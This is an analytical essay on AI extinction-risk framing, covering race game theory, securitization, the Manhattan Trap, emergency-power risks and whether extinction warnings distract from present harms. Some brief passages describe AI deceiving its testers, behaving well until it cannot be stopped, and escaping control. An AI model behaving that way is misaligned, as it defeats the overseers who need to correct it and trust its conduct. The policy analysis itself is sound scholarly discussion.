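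David Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, takes this much further. Krueger writes that preventing extinction should be "an overriding priority", since all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity dies out, and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. These conclusions depend on Krueger's separate judgement that extinction could be more likely than not, because irreversibility alone doesn't justify them. A large enough asteroid would also make every other effort meaningless, but we don't put asteroid defence above everything else, because a strike is so unlikely.

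We would probably also get some practice. Disasters often have smaller precursors, and Kasirzadeh proposes a confidential database of AI incidents modelled on the one in which airlines record near misses. If an AI deceives its testers in a laboratory, nobody dies and engineers can learn from it. On the accumulative hypothesis, there would be many such warnings. But we can learn about a disaster from near misses only if they resemble it. A near collision between aircraft makes the danger visible, but an AI that behaved well until nobody could stop it would have a reassuring record until then. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strongest when applied to a sudden or concealed loss of control and much weaker when applied to a slow decline.

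People still have to act on warnings when they arrive. Economists have studied this with games in which a group must pay enough into a common fund to avert a loss that would hit every member. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which the fund had to reach 150 tokens. Eight of ten groups succeeded when they knew the number, four when they knew only that it lay between 145 and 155, and none when the range was 140 to 160.

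Hurlstone and colleagues then gave 240 people, in groups of six, ten rounds to reach a target or lose 90 percent of their remaining money. A quarter of the groups knew the exact target, and the rest knew only a wide range. Halfway through, some of the groups with the wide range were given a narrower one. A range within 10 percent of the true value improved cooperation, though not reliably, and a range within 30 percent did not. Nobody knows at what level of capability an AI would escape control, so governments resemble the groups that failed. But the same line of research also gives the framing some support, because groups facing an uncertain threshold contribute more than groups facing none. Describing AI risk as a catastrophe instead of gradual damage may therefore help, even when it doesn't help enough. The players were risking a few dollars, however, and they knew that the threshold existed.

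### Saying what one believes

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who fear extinction from AI should say so openly. He claims that many people in AI policy have this fear but talk about milder dangers. Listeners pick up on social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of the belief encourages them to treat it as shameful. A softened warning also invites a weak remedy, and people notice when a proposal doesn't match the alarm behind it. If a bill asks for annual reports, for example, they may doubt that its sponsors really expect everyone to die.

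Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and the need for enforceable rules. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz was saying that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance was saying that it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares inferred that politicians had taken the bill for regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry, because nobody had clearly told them its purpose. He concedes that the episode can't settle the disagreement, since he and his friend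 each saw it as confirming their own view.

He considers the response to advance copies of the book better evidence. Of about seven national security professionals whom he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment, and few celebrities who received an unsolicited email replied. Some members of Congress praised the book privately but would not endorse it publicly. Praise for a book is also weak evidence that someone would vote for a law, and experiments that show different messages to random samples of people are a better test. The friend cautioned that blunt speech that worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023, which seems right.

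An easier claim to defend is that the extinction framing affects which policies people propose, as frames generally do. Barnett and Scher, who expect extinction by default, want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development on demand. They compare it with light regulation, an American project to win the race, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They rate the risk of losing control as low only for the Off Switch followed by a halt.

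Kasirzadeh objects that lawmakers need something they can observe. They can require a financial model to resist manipulation, or a driverless car to obey the speed limit, without deciding whether superintelligence is possible. Talk of extinction may sound like science fiction to practical legislators, and it may persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations. It also gives a poor picture of the field. Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar examined 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023 and found that a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways of making systems safer.

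However, the review shows what researchers had worked on, which may not be where the greatest danger lies. A law that aims to prevent extinction can also regulate things that inspectors can check, such as the number of chips, the data centres and the results of safety tests. Kasirzadeh is right that legislators can agree on incident reporting while disagreeing completely about superintelligence, and a campaigner who insists on settling the larger question first may get neither an answer to it nor a reporting law. But Soares's argument is compatible with asking for a modest law, provided that its sponsors say why they want it and why it isn't enough.

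Candour also means stating one's actual views. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 2 percent would not be candid if they announced that AI will kill us all, and one who worries about both extinction and fraud should mention both.

### A shared interest in survival

In an interview that MIRI's post quotes, Vance gave the usual reason for doubting that fear of extinction could restrain a great power. Asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Many people describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced.

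Supporters of extinction framing reply that a shared fear changes the incentives. They assume that both governments believe racing could kill everyone, that winning would not protect the winner, and that states want to survive. A small model shows how much these assumptions change the incentives. Two states each choose restraint or racing. If both restrain, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. But if either state races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe, in which case both get −D instead.

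When its rival restrains, a state gets 3 by restraining too. By racing it gets, on average, 5(1 − *p*) − *p*D. Restraint is therefore the best reply to restraint when

*p* ≥ 2 / (5 + D).

If D is 15, so that catastrophe is three times as bad as winning alone is good, the threshold is 10 percent. If D is 195, it is 1 percent. Here are the average payoffs when D is 15:

| Outcome | No risk | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
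|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 for the racer, −0.75 for the other | 1 for the racer, −3 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 0.2 each | −2.2 each |

If the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent, a state whose rival restrains still gains by racing, because it gets 4 rather than 3. At 20 percent, it loses by racing. But if the rival is already racing, racing is better at either probability, because the catastrophe threatens both states anyway and racing at least gives the state a share of the gains. Above the threshold, there are two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but neither will choose restraint without some confidence that the other will too.

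The confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint falls quickly as the risk rises. With D at 15 and *p* at 12 percent, a state should restrain itself if it is at least 69 percent sure that its rival will do the same. With *p* at 20 percent, it needs to be only 29 percent sure. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues more generally that the worse a race would be compared with cooperation, the less perfect verification has to be.

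More elaborate models share this basic structure. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), compares what a country gains from a better chance of coming first with the catastrophic harm that both countries would suffer. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is larger, they are in a coordination game with the same two stable outcomes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a game in which America and China end up sabotaging each other, and finds that adding cumulative existential risk to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

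There is less agreement about whether the real risk is above the threshold. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats 10 percent or more as a reasonable assumption, partly because states with little concern wouldn't be seeking an agreement anyway. On its figures, a state would need about 3 to 1 odds of winning the race before cheating made sense. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates, claims that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post that quotes him, calculates that 10 percent is enough if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. In that model, a threshold above 50 percent would mean that extinction was less bad than victory was good.

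Perhaps states care more about their rivals than about human survival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security by its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses. But this formula leaves out a disaster that kills both sides, which is what the fear of extinction is supposed to add. Katzke and Futerman offer a better example. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of causing a fatal loss of control, but that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, they will build.

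To include Vance's fear of losing to a rival in the worked game, suppose that a state that holds back while the other races gets −10 instead of 0. The threshold is still 10 percent, because a state whose rival holds back isn't in danger of losing. But at a risk of 20 percent, a state now needs to be 81 percent confident that its rival will hold back, up from 29 percent. The fear therefore doesn't turn the race back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does mean that the two countries need far better verification.

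The two governments also have to share the fear of extinction. If one puts the risk at 20 percent and the other at 2, the second still gains by racing alone, and no agreement will hold. Public warnings from scientists in both countries could help by showing each government what the other's experts believe. Official declarations are weaker evidence, because a state that planned to race would benefit if its rival held back, and so would have reason to claim to be alarmed.

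The conclusion that racing is the best reply to racing depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If one racer creates a 10 percent risk and two create 16 percent, then with D at 15 a state does better to restrain even while its rival races. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for added danger by letting the risk depend on how careful the winner was. They give racing a 15 percent chance of disaster. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that mutual restraint becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Once it is about 8.9 times as bad, a state should pause whatever its rival does. The first condition is easy to meet if the loss is everyone's life, and the second arguably is too, but the outcome depends on how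 governments value that loss, and they may not calculate this way.

One experiment gives some reason to doubt that the level of risk alone will change behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but increased their chance of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to how often players chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often when they were falling behind and after their opponent had chosen it. These two findings come from exploratory analyses, but they suggest that what players see a rival do matters a great deal. The setback hit only the player who had taken the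 risk, so the experiment didn't test fear of a shared catastrophe.

Verification is therefore essential to the argument from shared interest, but inspections that reveal whether a country is complying may also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence, because building it would require enormous data centres that other countries could see from outside. They admit that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power.

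An agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause during which both countries keep acquiring chips. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can reach the frontier where development stopped, and the less time the other has to respond. In Gan's illustrative example, a follower that secretly resumes work needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but fewer than 6 after two years. The agreement is worth keeping for both sides only until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling that cost makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. Plan A of the AI Futures Project, one of the best-known proposals for a verified pause, calls for a pause of five years.

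## Who is to be protected: humanity or the nation

The argument from a shared interest in survival works only if governments see advanced AI as a danger to everyone. They could also see it as a weapon that rival states might use against them. A system powerful enough to cause human extinction would also be powerful enough to defeat an army, so one official may respond to the warning by seeking a treaty and another by trying to build the system first.

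Political scientists analyse such cases with securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In this theory, a speaker with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valued, usually a nation, and that there is no time for normal procedures. If an audience, such as a legislature or the public, accepts the claim, measures that people would normally refuse, such as secret programmes or detention without trial, become legitimate. The book, as quoted by E-International Relations, likens the declaration to a bet or a promise, because saying the words is itself an act.

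A successful declaration shows only that the audience believed the threat was real. Scholars dispute what counts as success. Floyd, for example, doesn't require that the audience approve or that the threat be to survival. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the theory's founders, known as the Copenhagen School, warned that treating more problems as matters of security could lead to escalating responses outside the limits of law.

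Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to 25 texts on AI from American government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and news media. They distinguish the language of threat, which names an adversary and justifies exceptional measures, from the language of risk, which calls for precautions and continuing oversight. A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, referred to China 696 times. Of the labels they assigned to it, 10.7 percent were for militarization and 3.3 percent for regulation, compared with 1.6 and 20.3 percent for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

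Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* as threat language that treats humanity as what needs protection, partly because it compares AI to nuclear war. This classification is debatable because the statement asks for no extraordinary measure and also compares AI to pandemics, which governments handle partly through ordinary public health law.

### Why states fail to protect humanity

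Buzan and Wæver use the term macrosecuritization for cases where the thing to be protected is larger than a state. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009), they note that states easily come to see each other as threats, while people who speak for all of humanity struggle to find an audience. Rivals also strengthen the sense of belonging among a nation's members, but humanity has no rival unless people come to see AI as one.

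Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, wrote his doctoral dissertation on why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against threats to humankind. He completed it shortly before his death in March 2023, and a memorial post, *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, reprints the abstract. Sears argues that because no world authority can act for humanity, the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. They fail to agree when they fear a rival more than the common threat. Three conditions influence which fear prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, how much influence domestic groups have when they press for national security or for humanity's security, and what leaders believe about the threat.

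One of Sears's cases is the attempt to bring atomic energy under international control. On 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he told the delegates (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*). Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work and send inspectors into every country. No government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

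Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban and destroy the bombs before agreeing on inspection. It also refused to give up its veto. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan couldn't work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Baruch had named a threat to everyone's survival and asked for an extraordinary measure, but the audience that mattered most was a few leaders. President Truman was "only half persuaded" of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it, according to *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears. Sears's first condition fits too, because the distribution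 of power was unstable, with one country holding the bomb and another working hard to catch up.

But the terms of the plan might be enough to explain the refusal. Moscow would have had to admit inspectors while Washington still had its bombs, and the Americans would have kept their knowledge of how to make them whatever happened. A Soviet leader who feared for the species might also have refused. We can't separate the effect of the leaders' beliefs from the effect of the lopsided offer in this case. Still, it shows that a vivid warning of annihilation may not be enough to secure agreement, even when it comes from the government that has the weapon.

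The 2026 article also draws a lesson about timing from the atomic bomb. People disagreed at first about whether the bomb threatened humanity. By the time most recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around nuclear weapons, which made them hard to give up. If AI follows the same course, waiting for agreement about the danger could make control much harder. This supports early warnings, although those of 1946 did not stop governments from coming to rely on nuclear weapons.

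Measures that a government takes out of fear for the nation can also protect humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the United States ended its biological weapons programme to reduce the risk that its adversaries would acquire such weapons, and that states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention only afterwards. Similarly, a government that makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies also makes it harder for terrorists to steal them. But the biological precedent is only partly encouraging, because the convention has no inspection system and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing.

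### From a warning to a race

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that abstract threats such as superintelligence, which nobody has yet seen, are easier to securitize because the audience has no direct experience that contradicts the speaker. This helps politicians who warn about China as much as scientists who warn of a threat to humanity. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing AI with general human-level abilities through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The same year, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that those who had superintelligence would "wield complete dominance" over those who didn't, and that the free world had to get there first.

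In the United States, the national version of the warning has been used to argue against regulating AI companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because any rule that slows a company seems to help the enemy. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and finds that similar talk of threats leads to different measures because the institutions differ. Chinese authorities, for example, treat threats from AI as challenges to social stability and national development, and respond with comprehensive, state-led regulation. People who warn of extinction therefore have little control over how governments use the warning.

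### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman try to refute the case for a race to superintelligence by granting two premises it needs. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that states understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. They derive three dangers from these premises.

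The first danger is war. A rival that believes in the decisive advantage will regard an American project as a threat to its existence, and may attack data centres or chip factories before the work is finished. It could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Better security gives the rival more reason to attack, because it can no longer keep pace by stealing the research. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid an attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there is no race. The United States might hide the project, but its size makes this unlikely. Or the rival might expect to win the race, but then the race is so close that neither side has time for safety.

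The second danger is loss of control, which is both worse and more likely if the premise of decisive advantage is true. If a system could defeat any army, no army could stop it once it escaped control. Its abilities would also have to grow very quickly to give a decisive advantage, since rivals could match slow progress, and that would leave engineers less time to develop methods of control.

The third danger is domestic. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and their fellow citizens as the country would have over its enemies. A race to protect liberal democracy from China might therefore end it in the United States.

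The argument doesn't depend on governments caring about humanity. Sears thought a state that cares about its own survival should also care about the survival of the species, since no nation can outlive it. Katzke and Futerman answer with the example of American leaders who would risk extinction to avoid a more likely Chinese victory. They contrast such leaders with the physicist Arthur Compton, who, when discussing the fear that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Few governments reason like Compton, so an argument that can persuade nationalists is valuable.

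Both premises are open to doubt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. If Fearon is right, a rival has less reason to attack, but winning the race is also worth less, so his view doesn't support racing for dominance.

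The greater difficulty is that countries can race without accepting the first premise, that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman say that the dominant view in American politics favours a general technological lead over China rather than a rush to superintelligence. Companies and armies that compete for ordinary advantages, one model after another, might still reach superintelligence. The trap gives them no reason to stop, because they never assumed the advantage would be decisive.

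As for the second premise, Rendall and colleagues suspect that leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. This would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also make leaders careless about losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over data centres that seem to be doing harmless work. They allow that clear signs of an AI rapidly improving itself could change this, and recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, although players risk much less than real leaders do.

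The argument about domestic danger also depends on treating the state as a single actor. The people who decide whether to race may not share citizens' good reasons to fear a concentration of power. A leader who expected to control the superintelligence might welcome it, and the Chinese government has no liberal democracy to lose.

The trap is easier to escape if a race can still be avoided. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme could create the competitor its supporters fear.

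### The risks of the response

In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed that governments put humanity first. Hobson and Corry (2023) reply in *Existential security* by asking whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Humanity can't give orders, so particular people would have to exercise any special powers on its behalf.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, use the term "response risk" for the harm that a response to danger may cause. They argue that greater fear makes emergency powers easier to justify, and that no fear is greater than that of extinction. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a crisis to reassert their authority and hide it from scrutiny. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Act allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecution,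 and its provisions underpin much of the later surveillance network. Fear of nuclear war left the president with sole power to launch nuclear weapons and brought unprecedented secrecy to the military and intelligence agencies.

Cremer and Kemp also cite a study showing that more people died in natural disasters where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after controlling for the disaster's severity and size. This is weaker evidence, because governments may invoke more powers when a disaster is already going badly. The nuclear precedent is closer to AI, since it shows how a democracy responded to a weapon that might kill everyone.

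Cremer and Kemp's most striking example is a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considered what it would take to survive a technology that let small groups destroy civilization. He described a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones that officials monitor. His proposal was conditional on such a technology, but Cremer and Kemp think an aspiring autocrat could easily put the proposal to use.

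Cremer and Kemp favor action, but they criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which counts a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as itself an existential catastrophe. People who hold this view tend to dismiss bans, so they have to rely on controlling a dangerous technology after it exists. Cremer and Kemp would rather consider bans and moratoria, and would put proposed policies before assemblies of ordinary citizens, who would bear the risks.

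A ban needs enforcement, however, and how intrusive enforcement would be depends on what is needed to build dangerous AI. As long as building it requires data centres that are visible from outside, inspectors can leave private life alone. If people could one day train a dangerous system on ordinary computers, an effective ban would have to cover computers in offices and homes, and the surveillance that Cremer and Kemp fear would be much harder to avoid.

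Defenders of strong measures can reply that law can limit them. Many proposals need no emergency powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, much as regulators require of drug makers and the aviation industry. They think a system in which the government registers, monitors and controls every AI above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. Even then, a legislature can define the powers narrowly, subject them to court review and set an expiry date. Such limits are not always reliable. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

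Doing little also carries risks. Barnett and Scher compare strategies by rating the dangers each one leaves or creates. In their comparison, "lock-in" means a lasting and harmful political order, such as a global dictatorship.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
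| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour a halt. Even so, they don't rate a halt's risk of lock-in as low, so they evidently accept part of Cremer and Kemp's worry about it. But they give light regulation the same rating for lock-in, because someone could still use what the companies build to seize power.

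The Patriot Act also suggests that inaction can lead to emergency powers. Congress passed it within weeks of the September 11 attacks, when few members wanted to be seen objecting. If a government has no law on dangerous AI when the first serious accident happens, it is likely to write one under similar pressure, whereas a legislature that acts earlier has time to debate the limits of the powers it grants.

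## The charges of distraction and of serving AI companies

Cremer and Kemp worry about what a frightened government might do, but other critics think extinction warnings do damage even if no government uses emergency powers. They say the warnings draw attention away from present harms, and that AI companies profit as a result. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender for both complaints, and call the first the "distraction hypothesis".

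The usual argument for the distraction charge is that attention is limited. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) write in *AI going rogue?* that resources spent on one possible future inevitably come at the expense of another, or of a present problem. That is true, but we can't infer from it which problem will get less attention. A minister who starts reading about superintelligence might stop reading about biased hiring software, or about fisheries. Learning to worry about one danger from AI may also make it easier to worry about another.

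The hypothesis also combines three claims that need different evidence: that individuals worry less about present harms, that news media and legislatures give those harms less attention, and that money and talent move away from work on them. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

### What individuals worry about

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) says that talk of extinction paralyzes the public, leading people to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting a future apocalypse. If so, people who have just read about extinction should care less about biased software or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, had already tested this prediction in 2024, in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

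Each participant saw five headlines with their opening lines, or no headlines at all. Depending on their group, the headlines were about existential risk, present harms, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans, Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 recruited 4,800 Americans and used all three measures.

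These are the effects of the headlines about existential risk:

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
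| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of getting an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and that many tests will produce a few effects by chance.

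The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster. Ratings of present harms rose in six of the seven estimates, although only one of the six increases was statistically significant. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, those ratings should have fallen.

The exception is Study 2, in which people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less if they occurred. The drop of 0.42 points was the largest effect on any of the ten-point scales. Its adjusted P-value of 0.051 only just misses the conventional threshold, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the result. But when the question was repeated in Study 3, with a larger sample, there was a small and insignificant rise. Study 3 recruited only Americans, so a distraction effect limited to British readers remains possible, though there is no obvious reason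 to expect one.

In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, so perhaps many of them weren't picturing the death of everyone when they rated existential harms.

The experiments measured how reading five headlines affected people's answers in the same survey, so they can't show the effect of three years of headlines. Respondents using a rating scale can also rate every danger highly, whereas a campaigner who can organise only one petition has to choose among them. Still, the simplest version of the distraction charge, that fear of extinction displaces a person's other fears, has little support.

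### News media and legislatures

Attention could be scarcer in institutions than for individuals, because summits and parliaments have limited time for each issue. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, claim there is a "visibility gap" between the real consequences of AI and the speculative risks that officials discuss. They sorted the harms described in 167 papers into 14 categories, and argue that two of the most prominent international initiatives, Britain's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, concentrated on catastrophe rather than on these harms. Their review shows how much researchers had documented, but it doesn't measure how much attention officials gave those harms.

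The summit, held in November 2023, fits the description. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they weren't dismissing bias or misinformation, but thought national governments and existing international processes could handle them better. This division of labour is reasonable as long as someone does deal with bias and misinformation.

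President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued five months after the *Statement on AI Risk*, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, had warned that talk of hypothetical dangers diverts money and legislators' attention, but she praised the order for its breadth. Between June and November that year, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference.

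Google search data weakly support the same conclusion. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. In a simple statistical model that controls for growing interest in AI generally, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other topics showed no detectable effect. But the model assumes that no other event influenced both kinds of search, and a single famous copyright lawsuit would be enough to violate that assumption.

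*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 news articles that reported negative effects of AI, published by 157 outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used GPT-4o to sort the effects into categories, and an article could fall into several. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent of the articles, compared with 50.6 percent for societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9 percent for legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Environmental damage appeared less often than any of these, in 1.86 percent.

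Existential risks appeared more often in right-leaning outlets (9.1 percent of articles) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 percent). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, found that when right-leaning American outlets covered the safety and failures of AI systems, they concentrated on mass harm or extinction, while left-leaning outlets wrote about systems that don't work well, such as chatbots whose guardrails break easily. Readers of right-leaning outlets might well think that "AI safety" means preventing mass harm or extinction.

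These shares are based on the number of articles, regardless of prominence, so a story about extinction that dominated the news for a week could count for no more than a paragraph about deepfakes in a local paper. They also pool nearly three years of coverage, so they can't show whether extinction stories displaced others. That would require comparing coverage before and after the warnings.

Legislation is stronger evidence than headlines of which AI risks get attention, and American states have produced a lot of it. *The State of State AI* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) classifies 2.9 percent of 2025 bills as concerning frontier or foundation models, the large general systems at the centre of extinction warnings, and another 5.4 percent as concerning AI safety. Employment accounted for 9.6 percent, and automated decisions and other high-risk uses for 11.7 percent. *Where State AI Legislation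 Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counts 109 new state AI laws by 1 July 2026. Fourteen of them regulate companion chatbots, and at least six restrict how health insurers may use AI. Only Illinois was about to enact a law on the safety of frontier models.

Babwah Brennen also reports the near-total collapse of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination, including Colorado's decision to scale back the law it had passed in 2024. Pressure from Washington is a more likely cause than extinction warnings, which critics fear crowd out action on such harms. The states passed hardly any frontier laws, so they weren't passing them in place of discrimination laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. The order spared laws on child safety, and the states then turned to that subject.

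Arvind Narayanan, who strongly doubts extinction estimates, used to make the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He thinks the argument is wrong about both public opinion and the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, campaigners on safety and on present harms have often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, though they have been reluctant to cooperate.

We can't tell from any of this what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. A count of laws leaves out bills that committees never got round to and the hours their staff spent on superintelligence. To measure those, someone would have to study committee agendas, staff time and the questions legislators asked before and after they heard the warnings.

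### Money, talent and two research communities

The clearest early evidence about funding comes from foundations that support work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the extinction warnings, it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the industry, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms but gave no timetable.

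The funding didn't disappear in the first few months. This is limited evidence, because foundations are slow to change direction and a handful of grants can't represent a whole field.

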